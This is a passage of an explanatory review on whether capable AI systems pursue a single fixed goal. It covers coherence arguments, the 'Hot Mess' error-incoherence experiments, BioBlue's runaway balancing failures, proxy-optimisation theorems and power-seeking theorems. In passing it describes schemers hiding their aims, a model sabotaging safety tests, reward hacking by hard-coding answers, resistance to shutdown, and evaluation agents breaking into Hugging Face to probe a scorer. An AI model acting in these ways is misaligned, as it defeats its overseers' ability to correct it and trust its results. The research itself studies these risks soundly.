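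Soares offered this as a clarification of his views, without arguing for them. His last claim does not depend on completeness or money pumps, and it resembles Flint's definition of an optimising system, which also ignores the system's internal workings. As an as-if claim about systems that steer the world effectively, it is plausible, but it doesn't imply that their objective stays the same. A ship's autopilot holds its course despite wind and currents, and it will hold a different course just as firmly if the captain enters one.

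The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist has asked why anyone should expect an advanced AI's goal to be fixed and unaffected by anything the system learns. Such an AI could revise its beliefs, methods and concepts, so it is odd to assume that its goal would be exempt. The usual answer is that an agent will protect its goal, because a future self with a different goal would do less to achieve the present one. This explains why a goal might persist once it governs how the system changes itself, but not how a messy system comes to have such a goal.

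Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, discussed a related doubt, that an AI may have to keep working out what its goals mean. Suppose an AI wants to make water and then learns that water can contain ordinary hydrogen or deuterium, a heavier form. Part of it might favour ordinary water and another part heavy water, and each might keep undoing the other's work. Or the AI might decide that heavy water was what it wanted all along, or put 90% of its resources into one and 10% into the other. Bensinger thinks it may be arbitrary whether we call the second outcome a change of goal or a discovery about the old one. On his reading, Soares's claim is only that capable agents tend to stop fighting themselves. If one part controlled the AI on Mondays and Tuesdays and another for the rest of the week, each would have a reason to disempower the other. One might win, or they might compromise and merge.

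Bensinger's answer allows goals to change through learning. This addresses much of nostalgebraist's complaint but also concedes much of the claim that the goal is fixed. The answer works best when the parts of the system can plan and make agreements, as John and David could. Habits such as being careful around glassware and working quickly in the loading bay do not plan to disempower each other. If a system consists mostly of such habits, something else would have to make them consistent, such as further training or a part of the system that does plan.

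### The cost of keeping goals separate

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Jessica Taylor, who quotes Bostrom's wording of it from *Superintelligence*, finds it ambiguous. Beren Millidge separates two versions in *Orthogonality is expensive*. One is that designers could build a capable system with any goal. The other, which he discusses, is that a system could switch between arbitrary goals while it runs.

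A system could switch goals easily if it had a model of the world, a planner and a reward function as separate parts. An engineer could give it a new goal by replacing only the reward function. But it would have to plan every move from scratch, which is slow. Model-free systems skip this planning and so act much faster, but what they have learned may be useless for a different reward. Some learn only the facts about the world that matter for the reward they trained on, so they lack information that another goal would require.

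Millidge concludes that full separation is one end of a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency, and he sees no reason to treat it as the default. Commenters pointed out that this does not refute the orthogonality thesis, which is only about what is possible. One also suggested that language models are fairly flexible, since they can pursue most goals that a person could plausibly have.

The argument gives reason to doubt that an advanced AI will contain a separate goal component, but no reason to doubt that its aims will be stable. It may even be a reason to expect stable aims. If a system's goal is spread through everything it knows how to do, the system may find it hard to pursue anything else, and an engineer would find it hard to locate and replace the goal.

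### What the argument still needs

The mathematics applies to a given set of options and a given set of preferences. A utility function can represent preferences that satisfy the axioms, and an agent with circular preferences will lose money if it meets the right series of trades and keeps paying for what it prefers. We need several further premises to conclude that a highly capable AI will act as if it had one fixed goal.

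The system's preferences must concern things such as crates, money or its own continued operation, not just its own sequence of actions. It must be able to rank nearly all of its options. Its losses must be large and frequent enough to justify the effort of removing them, and someone or something must remove them. The preferences must also stay much the same while the system learns, which no theorem about one set of preferences can guarantee.

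All of these are at least partly empirical, and some also depend on design. For example, developers might deliberately leave gaps in a system's preferences, which Thornley hopes could help to make an AI that doesn't resist shutdown. Researchers can offer a system the same swaps in different orders, start it afresh to see whether it chooses the same way, and repeat the test after more training. The argument concerns systems more capable than today's, so the most useful evidence would show whether systems become more consistent as they become more capable.

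## How single-minded are language models in experiments?

If capable systems tend towards a single fixed goal, their mistakes should become more consistent as they improve, because a system that competently pursues a wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time. In a 2023 essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, now at Anthropic, suggested instead that more intelligent entities behave less coherently, so a very capable AI might fail by undermining itself rather than by steadily pursuing a goal nobody wanted.

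Sohl-Dickstein's evidence was a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, reports that the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

The survey measures opinion, and its questions mixed two meanings of coherence. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique by the forum writer RobertM, notes that the survey explained coherence partly as fitting a single fixed utility function and partly as not undermining oneself. A woman with a job, a garden and a choir has too many aims to fit the first description well, but she may fit the second. Another commenter suggests that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than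 ten employees, though it is far more capable. Both remarks suggest that respondents were partly rating how many projects an entity has.

### Measuring inconsistency

Hägele and colleagues replaced opinions with a measurement. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from their average. Suppose the right answer is 10 and error is the average squared distance from it. A model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its error is 9 and its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average, so its error of 9 is all variance and its error-incoherence is 1. A model that answers 10 half the time and 14 the other half averages 12. Its bias² and variance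 are both 4, so its error is 8 and its error-incoherence is 0.5. For a set of questions, error-incoherence is the total variance divided by the total error.

Hägele and colleagues estimated bias and variance by running the same trained model repeatedly on each question, generally at least 30 times, rather than by training the model several times, as statisticians usually do. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters.

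Two of the tests were multiple-choice: GPQA, which covers scientific reasoning, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. Each run on these also had different worked examples in the prompt. The main measure for multiple-choice questions compares probabilities instead of numbers:

error = KL(*y*, *f̄*) + average of KL(*f̄*, *f*)

Here *y* puts all the probability on the correct option, *f* is the model's probabilities in one run, *f̄* is a kind of average of *f* over all the runs, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term corresponds to bias² and the second is the variance. Two other ways of scoring the answers gave qualitatively similar results.

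In SWE-bench, a model acts as an agent to fix reported faults in a software project. Hägele and colleagues recorded which of the project's automatic tests the model's code passed in each run, and compared this with passing all of them. They also used questions about advanced AI risk, including one about disconnection, first with answer options and then without. The open-ended versions have no single right answer to measure bias against, so the researchers measured only how much the answers differed in meaning. Sonnet 4 answered the disconnection question differently in nearly every run.

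### Longer runs are less consistent

The firmest finding is that variance made up a larger share of error on questions that models reasoned about for longer. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by a model's average reasoning length, divided them into groups of equal size, and found this pattern in all the models and tasks. They found it on SWE-bench too when they counted actions. There, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose fastest, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less.

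Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at their median length. The longer and shorter halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half was substantially less consistent.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the correlation but suggests that it would appear whoever was doing the reasoning, because a long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the options in a multiple-choice question than a short chain can. This explanation seems quite possible, and the split at the median does not rule it out. If it is right, we can still predict that long runs will vary more, but the correlation is much weaker evidence that language models are poor at pursuing goals.

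Length itself may not cause error-incoherence either. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, performance improved and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. They think larger budgets probably help models backtrack and correct themselves. An unusually long answer may therefore be partly the result of a run going wrong.

Averaging several answers also reduces error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging *E* answers divides the variance by *E* and does not change the bias. For example, if bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.4, the error-incoherence is 80%. Averaging eight answers reduces the variance to 0.05 and the error-incoherence to 33%. This works for exam questions, but not for an agent's actions that cannot be undone, such as deleting a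 file.

### Larger models

In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on questions of every kind. Their errors were also more consistent on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, although the rise was noisy.

A model's bias and variance can both fall while its error-incoherence rises. Suppose bias² falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and variance falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The error drops from 0.8 to 0.3, but the error-incoherence rises from 50% to 67% because bias² fell by a larger proportion than variance. Something like this happened on the hardest questions.

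It also happened in an experiment with small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, which Hägele and colleagues trained to imitate an optimiser. The task was to find the lowest point of

*f*(*x*) = ½(*x* − *b*)ᵀ*A*(*x* − *b*)

which is a bowl with its bottom at *b*. They chose the matrix *A* so that the bowl curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. An ordinary program walked down the bowl in steps of fixed length, and the transformers learned to predict each step from the current position, with both written out as digits. Each transformer then had to walk down by itself, following its own predictions.

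Error-incoherence rose as the walks went on. As the transformers got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which Hägele and colleagues interpret as learning the right objective sooner than learning to follow it reliably over many steps. RobertM objects that the small transformers missed the bottom because they lacked skill, and that this sort of bias is no evidence about wrong goals. One commenter replied that the result is still some evidence that models learn the right target first. That evidence is weak, because every training example came from a program already heading for the right target, which gave the transformers little opportunity to learn a wrong one.

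RobertM also thinks that the paper's abstract emphasises the wrong results. He says that with Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein answered that two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison show a robust positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence. But those two are the survey and the toy optimiser. The third setting, the only one that tests language models on questions, gave mixed results. A revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship as inconsistent, which seems right.

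Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. A language model generating text moves through an enormous space of possible states, and almost none of the systems that could move through such a space would optimise a fixed function. RobertM's post quotes Claude Opus 4.5's reply that almost none of them would produce grammatical English either, yet training produces models that do so well enough. Sohl-Dickstein agrees, and says his point is only that developers have to work for every useful property. On that reading, the argument gives no reason to expect reliable optimisation to be harder to train than good aims. The argument has the same weakness as counting possible utility functions to show that an agent's aims will be contextual.

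### A share of error can mislead

Much of the dispute came from the word "coherence". In the discussion under RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors conceded that the word had caused confusion and offered "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In the same reply, the author agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. The abstract in ICLR's listing of *The Hot Mess of AI* calls the measure "incoherence", while the current version of the paper calls it "error-incoherence".

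The new name helps because the measure covers only failures. A commenter found the paper's premise ridiculous, given that AI companies are competing to build agents that stay on task for longer. Sohl-Dickstein replied to a similar point that the companies are reducing total error, with no particular pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. A model that finishes 95% of its day-long tasks would be much more reliable than a predecessor that finished half, even if its remaining failures all differed from one another.

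RobertM makes the related complaint that a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent, and he sees no reason to find this reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein thinks it is somewhat reassuring, because any wrong goal such a model pursued would differ between copies and over time. RobertM also says the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, systems that hide their aims until they can act on them. Sohl-Dickstein answers that a schemer would consistently produce an outcome we don't want, so its failures would appear as bias.

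That is true only if the schemer acts in nearly every run. Suppose a model writes code that passes a safety test in 90% of runs, and deliberately sabotages it in the same way in the other 10%. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.9. Bias² is then 0.1² = 0.01, variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the error-incoherence is 90%. Nearly all of the error counts as variance, even though the sabotage is consistent, because variance depends on how the failures differ from the successes as well as from each other. A high score therefore doesn't rule out that a model has a goal.

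Random-looking behaviour can also serve a goal. A commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws rock is consistent but easy to beat, so the best strategy is to choose at random, with equal odds for each option.

### Where the target is wrong

The tasks in the experiments mostly had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues do not think that their training objectives were meaningfully misspecified. They divide bias into two parts to show what misspecification would change:

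bias = bias from the training objective + bias from misspecification

The first part is the gap between what the model does on average and what training rewarded, as with the CoinRun agent. The second is the gap between what training rewarded and what the designers intended, as with a coding model that has learned to pass tests by hard-coding the expected answers.

Suppose the designers want an answer of 10, training rewards an answer of 14, and the model averages 15 with a variance of 25. The bias is 1 + 4 = 5, so the error is 5² + 25 = 50, half of which is variance. If the model improves until it always gives the answer that training rewards, the error falls to 4² = 16, all of which is bias. So a model that keeps improving on a badly specified task will end up making perfectly consistent mistakes. Hägele and colleagues expect misspecification to dominate the error in such cases, and they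 conclude that research on reward hacking and badly chosen goals becomes relatively more important.

Hägele and colleagues predict more broadly that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In the revised post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry. The experiments don't show how often a model will have a stable wrong goal on an open-ended task, because measuring bias requires a target that everyone accepts. They acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about hidden aims. They did the research in the summer of 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models.

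*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that different faults can produce the same inconsistency. An agent may lose track of its instructions during a long task, fail to look for information it needs, or have both the instructions and the information and still choose badly because of faulty values. The post proposes repeating the relevant instructions just before the agent decides. If the failure disappears, the agent had lost track of them. If it persists, the next step is to give the agent a way to ask for information. Only failures that survive both changes would point to the agent's values. The post predicts that losing track of instructions accounts for most of the measured inconsistency, but does not test this.

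### Models that stop balancing

In *BioBlue* (2025, revised February 2026), Pihlakas and Kuriakose found failures that look more like single-minded pursuit. They gave two small and now old language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, simple control tasks with several things to balance, including homeostatic objectives. Each model ran for ten trials of 100 steps. At every step it saw the current state, answered with whole numbers, and received its rewards as text.

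One task was to harvest potatoes that grow back faster when more remain. Neither model settled into a steady, sustainable harvest. Claude tended to take too much and GPT-4o mini too little. In one trial, GPT-4o mini was still cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 when the stock had been at its limit for some time. In another task, both models largely kept a single quantity near a target despite random changes.

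They did much worse with two quantities, each with its own target of 100. The model could raise either level by consuming resources, which were unlimited, but when a level was too high, it could only consume nothing and wait. In one trial, GPT-4o mini managed both levels well for about 40 steps and then began to consume too much for the second. By step 100, that level was 227 above its target. In another trial, its consumption for the second quantity reached 325 units in a single step, and the level ended almost 11,000 above the target.

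In the last task, the model allocated up to 10 units per step between two stores. Each extra unit in a store added less reward than the one before, so keeping the stores balanced gave a higher total reward. In one trial, Claude began with fairly even splits, then shifted towards the first store with splits of 7 and 3, 8 and 2, and 9 and 1. From step 11 it put all 10 units in the first store, and it ended with 1,076 units there and 154 in the other. If the reward for a store were the logarithm of its contents, an extra unit in the second store would by then have added about seven times as much reward as one in the first.

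Adding a sentence to the prompt about the benefits of balance improved performance, but some trials still failed. In one failed trial, GPT-4o mini finished with 125 units in one store and 1,105 in the other.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not report overall failure rates. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a forum post on the project by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Gupta, reports that some trials succeed to the end and that models that start to fail usually do not recover. Pihlakas argues in the discussion that averages would hide the pattern, because failures begin at different steps and may favour either quantity. This is a good reason to publish the individual trials, as the project does, but not to leave out a count of how many failed. Without that count, we can't tell how typical the striking examples are.

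Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that the failures resemble runaway optimisers, though they make no claim about the mechanism. The resemblance is only partial. In the trial that ended almost 11,000 above target, consumption of the second resource rose through 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35, and was still rising by 5 at a time near the end. A system maximising its consumption of an unlimited resource would have consumed an enormous amount at once. The model also kept the first quantity close to its target in the steps that the paper prints, often by interrupting the sequence to replenish it. Its behaviour looks more like continuing a number pattern than maximising anything, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose list this kind of self-imitation among their possible explanations.

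Their other suggestions include a learned tendency to maximise when uncertain, and training on weighted sums of separate rewards, which might give a model little practice at balancing. The trial in which Claude moved all 10 units to one store fits either suggestion, but it also fits self-imitation, since the model could have been continuing the pattern 7, 8, 9, 10. One test would be to hide the earlier answers and show the model only the current levels, which contain everything the task requires. If it then kept balancing, self-imitation would be the more likely cause.

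### Asking models what they prefer

Researchers can also look for a single function in what models say. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) required language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted utility functions to their choices.

A simple version of such a fit assumes that a model picks X over Y with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*u*(X) − *u*(Y)))), so larger differences in utility produce more reliable choices. Suppose a model picks a holiday over a bicycle 73% of the time, and a bicycle over a book 73% of the time. Each difference in utility is then 1, so the holiday is 2 above the book, and the model should pick it over the book 88% of the time. If it does, the function has correctly predicted that rate from the other two. If the model picks the book more often than the holiday, no function of this form fits its choices. A good fit is therefore more informative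 than the fit of a trivial function that can match any behaviour.

It still falls well short of showing that a model has values and acts on them. A forced choice doesn't allow the answer that two options can't be ranked. The person torn between two countries might pick each half the time, and the fit would give both countries equal utility. The preferences would then be complete partly because the question required a choice.

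The order of the options can also distort the result. If the researcher presents each pair in both orders, a model that always picks the first option will choose each outcome half the time and appear indifferent between all of them. Wording may matter too, so researchers need to phrase the same comparison in several ways.

Even stable answers may describe a role that the model is playing. A model that has learned how a polite assistant answers questions about holidays and bicycles can give very consistent replies, and a different prompt might produce different but equally consistent ones. Stated choices also may not predict actions. The models in *BioBlue* would presumably have said that, with a target of 100, a level of 100 is better than 11,000. The useful test is whether a function fitted to a model's answers predicts what it does in a long task when it has something to gain or lose.

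### Consistent within a run, inconsistent between runs

*The Hot Mess of AI*, by Hägele and colleagues, compares separate runs of the same task, while *BioBlue*, by Pihlakas and Kuriakose, follows a single run from step to step. This difference can make their results seem to conflict. Suppose one run of the two-target task ends with the first quantity 200 above its target and the second exactly right, and another run ends the other way round. On average each quantity is 100 too high, so bias² is 100² + 100² = 20,000, and the variance is also 20,000. Half of the error therefore counts as inconsistency, even though the model put all the excess into one quantity in each run.

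The author who proposed the name "cross-sample error-consistency" made the same distinction, noting that the paper did not study whether errors within one transcript resemble each other. They probably often do, because a language model reads its own earlier output. A small accident early in a run can turn into a habit, and different accidents can lead to different habits in other runs. This would explain why runs differ more as they get longer, and why a single long run can look obsessive.

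Something similar may be true of aims that arise from a particular situation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

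A model can do a great deal of purposeful work towards an aim like that during an evaluation without pursuing it anywhere else. The same model could still show stable preferences in forced-choice tests, because the questions are too short for it to drift. All of these results fit a system whose aims depend heavily on its instructions, its surroundings and what it has already done in the current run. A single function might describe one run of such a system quite well but predict the next one poorly. To find out whether this changes as models improve, researchers would need to repeat long tasks many times with each new model, and record how steadily it pursues an aim within each run and how often separate runs settle on the same aim.

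## Which arguments about AI risk depend on a single objective?

If an AI's aims shift from one run to the next, some arguments about AI risk lose a premise and others hardly change. Two of the best-known arguments come with mathematical models of a maximiser. The first is that an AI will do harm by pursuing a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what people want. The second is that an AI will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In both cases, the number of aims matters less than what the aims leave out.

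### What a proxy leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who relies on a robot to improve the world. She cares about several features of the world and wants more of each. Each feature has a lowest possible level, and resources are limited, so raising one feature eventually means lowering another. She can't describe everything she cares about, so she gives the robot a proxy that depends on only some of the features. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

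Suppose there are 12 units of resources to divide among three features, and the person's true utility is

√*x*₁ + √*x*₂ + √*x*₃

The best division is (4, 4, 4), which gives a true utility of 6. The proxy omits the third feature, so the robot maximises √*x*₁ + √*x*₂. It moves the third feature's units to the other two and ends at (6, 6, 0). The proxy rises from 4 to 4.9, and true utility falls from 6 to 4.9.

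Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles in any state, every feature the proxy omits will be at its lowest level. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted feature slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature that the proxy covers. This would increase the proxy, so the robot would not have settled yet.

The amount of harm depends on the person's true utility function. If it is the sum of square roots, she loses less than a fifth of her utility. If it is the product of the three features, her utility falls from 64 to 0. The product is the better model when each feature is essential, as breathable air is.

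Pursuing a proxy can also help at first. Starting from (1, 1, 10), which is worth 5.2 on the sum of roots, the robot raises true utility to 6 at (4, 4, 4), then lowers it by continuing to (6, 6, 0). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the same pattern in a model of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, and the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. If all four start at 5, the total is 20. Maximising only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to 0, for a total of 14.1. In their simulations, optimising any pair of the four features eventually did harm.

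Their main theorem, about losses without limit, has two conditions. The first, which they call compactness, is roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The second is that at least one omitted feature can fall low enough.

An example in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows why the second condition matters. Someone cares about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*. Her true utility is *x* + *y*, and resources are limited by 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. A robot maximises a proxy, happiness alone. If neither feature can go below 0, the robot ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0. Her true utility is then about 4.25, which is a loss if she started at (3, 3) but a small gain if she started at (2, 2). If beauty could fall to −10, the robot would push it there for an extra 0.07 of happiness, and her true utility would be about −5.7.

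### Does the proxy model prove too much?

Neth objects that the theorem is too weak in one way, because it shows only that maximising a proxy would make things worse if some omitted feature could fall far enough. The example of the person who starts at (2, 2) shows that he is right. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state this condition openly, so his objection applies only to people who quote the result without it.

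He also objects that compactness is too strong, because a utility function with a lowest possible value can't satisfy it. For example, the formula 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*x* + *y*))) squeezes *x* + *y* into the range from 0 to 1. The new function ranks every state as before and the robot behaves the same way, but the theorem no longer applies. This objection is less damaging than it looks, because the theorem is about utility falling without limit, which a function with a lowest value can't do. The squeezed function does show that proxies can do harm in cases the theorem doesn't cover, such as the 12-unit example.

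Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every best possible state, at least one omitted feature is above its lowest level. The robot's final state then can't be the best one. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its lowest level now, and every possible state with that feature at its lowest is worse than the present. The robot must then eventually leave people worse off than when it started. Suppose there are 12 units to divide among three features, and a state's value is the sum of their square roots. Both conditions hold if the robot starts at (4, 4, 4). If it starts at (0, 0, 12), which is worth about 3.5, Minimal Balance still holds but Actual Balance does not, and the robot leaves people better off by moving to (6, 6, 0).

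Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. If the robot will take a feature to its lowest level, and every such state is worse than the present, it follows immediately that the robot will make things worse. Actual Balance is still useful because it replaces an abstract condition with one that people can check, for example by asking whether anything could make up for losing all of the world's clean air.

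Neither set of conditions requires the robot to have exactly one function. Suppose it has two routines, one gathering resources for the first feature and one for the second, and nothing trades them off against each other. If no amount of resources is enough for either routine, the third feature still ends up with nothing. The argument does require that no aim covers the third feature and that the other aims are never satisfied.

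The result changes a good deal if either of these changes. If the proxy gives the third feature half its proper weight instead of omitting it, the robot stops at about (5.3, 5.3, 1.3), which is worth 5.77 on the sum and 38 on the product. If the proxy instead stops rising once each of the first two features has 5 units, the robot can stop at (5, 5, 2), which is worth 5.89 on the sum and 50 on the product.

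An aim that can be satisfied is only a partial safeguard, though. With 9 units in total, the robot would still end at (4.5, 4.5, 0). Even with 12, it has no reason to leave the spare 2 units where they are, so it might waste them or knock them over.

The argument also depends on the proxy staying the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can do much better by revising it. They define a feature's sensitivity as the true utility it currently adds per unit of resources. At (1, 1, 10), the first two features have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the third about 0.16, so a proxy that covers only the first two works well. At (4, 4, 4), all three sensitivities are equal, and the person should stop the robot. If the robot wastes nothing, a proxy made of the most sensitive features increases true utility as long as the steps are small enough. If the person keeps updating the proxy to cover the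 features that are currently the most and least sensitive, and the robot leaves the others alone, the robot eventually reaches the best state.

Neth replies that to do this she would have to measure every feature and her own true utility, and that people use proxies because they can't. He finds a weaker rule more plausible, which is to pursue the best available proxy, stop when things get worse, and try to construct a better one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several other works that would limit how hard a system optimises. All of these help only if someone controls the changes. If an AI's aims drift by accident, its proxy changes too, but nothing steers the drift towards what the proxy omits.

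The weaker rule also assumes that people notice the harm in time and that the AI lets them switch it off.

### From almost any goal to power

Steve Omohundro, in 2008, and Nick Bostrom, in 2012, argued that an AI might resist being switched off or having its goal changed. An AI that makes paperclips will make more if it keeps running, keeps its present goal and acquires more resources. These things would also help an AI that fetches coffee or proves theorems. Things that are useful for many different goals are called instrumental subgoals. If there are any, we can predict something about what an AI will do without knowing its final goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that neither writer said much about power as such, but that most of the subgoals they proposed are ways of getting or keeping it.

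Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the argument into claims of increasing strength. Goal Realization is the claim that some things, such as money or staying in operation, would help a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that these agents would pursue those things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

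Goal Realization doesn't imply either of the others, because agents have more than one goal. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which can seek power without destroying every rival, perhaps because they give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. This example is less reassuring than Thorstad's, because states also fear retaliation, and a sufficiently powerful AI might not.

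Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The simplest candidate is raising the probability that the goal comes about. The mathematical versions of the argument use roughly this definition, which gives definite results.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied agents in a finite set of situations, each with its own reward. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

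POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the reward in situation *s*, and V\*(*s*) is the largest total reward an agent can collect from *s* onwards. γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit.

Suppose each situation's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently off stays in one situation, so its power is the average reward there, ½. An agent that can choose between two situations and stay in the better one has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

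The result about shutdown concerns agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. Suppose such an agent can end up in a library, in a workshop or switched off, and that the rewards for these outcomes are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Being switched off gets the 3 in two of the six possible assignments, so in the other four the agent does best by staying on. If the agent had 99 places to go instead of two, being switched off would be best in only 1% of the assignments.

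Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. Under fairly broad conditions, if you shuffle any reward function's rewards among the situations in every possible way, at least half of the resulting functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, raises the figure to at least three-quarters for the small example in the original paper. This matches the simple count, because the agent in that example has three places to stay besides being off.

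Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents will gather resources at other people's expense. They say they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking would disempower anyone else. They also acknowledge that real tasks involve hidden information, that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that designers don't pick reward functions at random.

Thorstad emphasises these gaps. An agent that seeks power in the formula's sense is only putting itself in a better position to achieve its goals, which might include saving whales. He thinks resistance to shutdown belongs at a later stage of the risk argument, where it explains why we couldn't stop a machine that was already trying to disempower us, but not why the machine would try. He seems right about the theorem, although a machine that won't let anyone correct it is a serious problem whatever its goals are.

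Thorstad also objects to the counting itself. Suppose engineers replace the single off state with a network of harmless internal states, which he calls Dreamland. The AI can never leave once it enters. If there are 99 ordinary places to stay and 900 dream states, the best outcome is in Dreamland for about 90% of the shuffles. By the original reasoning, most AIs would choose to enter Dreamland, which amounts to being switched off. A defender can reply that any sensible agent would value the dream states about equally because they are so similar. Thorstad agrees, but points out that the defender is then relying on what agents are likely to value rather than on a count.

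His last objection is that the shuffles have no bearing on how an agent behaves. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal. That doesn't make him any more likely to become one, because his values came from his upbringing rather than from a shuffle.

Attempts to predict a network's aims by counting possible utility functions have the same weakness. It means we can't determine by counting whether training will produce good values, but it isn't evidence that training will. Turner and colleagues had already suggested that a reward function without bad incentives might be hard to find, even for someone trying to find one.

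Later work by Turner and Tadepalli drops the assumption of optimal behaviour and considers decision-makers that range from optimal to random, including some that learn from their environment. Turner has come to regard the focus on optimal policies as misleading. Their newer argument depends on whether someone can redirect the system towards different outcomes by changing its settings. If most of the outcomes it could aim at require it to stay on, most settings will keep it on. The power-seeking result therefore no longer requires a perfect maximiser, which is a large part of the single-objective model. It still depends on a count, now of settings, and training doesn't choose settings at random either.

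### Agents with random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, examines the argument without relying on rewards. He asks what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random, and finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. The agent would also be somewhat biased towards choices that open up more options, because more plans include them, and somewhat biased against them, because they leave more to chance. Gallow doesn't know which of these two biases would be stronger in a particular case.

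One of his results is that any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one. A reader of an early draft objected that this can be true even if most of the best plans have the same first step. If 90 out of 100 plans begin with the agent improving its technology, a random set of desires will favour one of those plans about 90% of the time. The objection is sound as far as it goes, but it again depends on counting plans, and so on who decides what counts as a separate plan.

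The bias towards keeping one's desires is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a third philosopher, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, an AI could be perfectly rational and still let its developers change them.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the original argument. He models an agent that moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events, and whose utility depends only on the final outcome. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption". He doesn't defend it with money-pump arguments, which he doubts can establish it. He concludes that the claim about power contains an element of truth but may not predict much, because options often can't be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants.

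Suppose one door leads to a choice between outcomes A and B, and another leads to a choice between C and D. Neither door gives more power than the other, so an agent's preference between them depends entirely on which outcomes it likes. A third door that leads to a free choice among all four is at least as good as either of them, whatever the agent wants. Tarsney therefore thinks the argument is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Unfortunately, this makes it least informative about the systems we can safely test.

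### Several aims and an off switch

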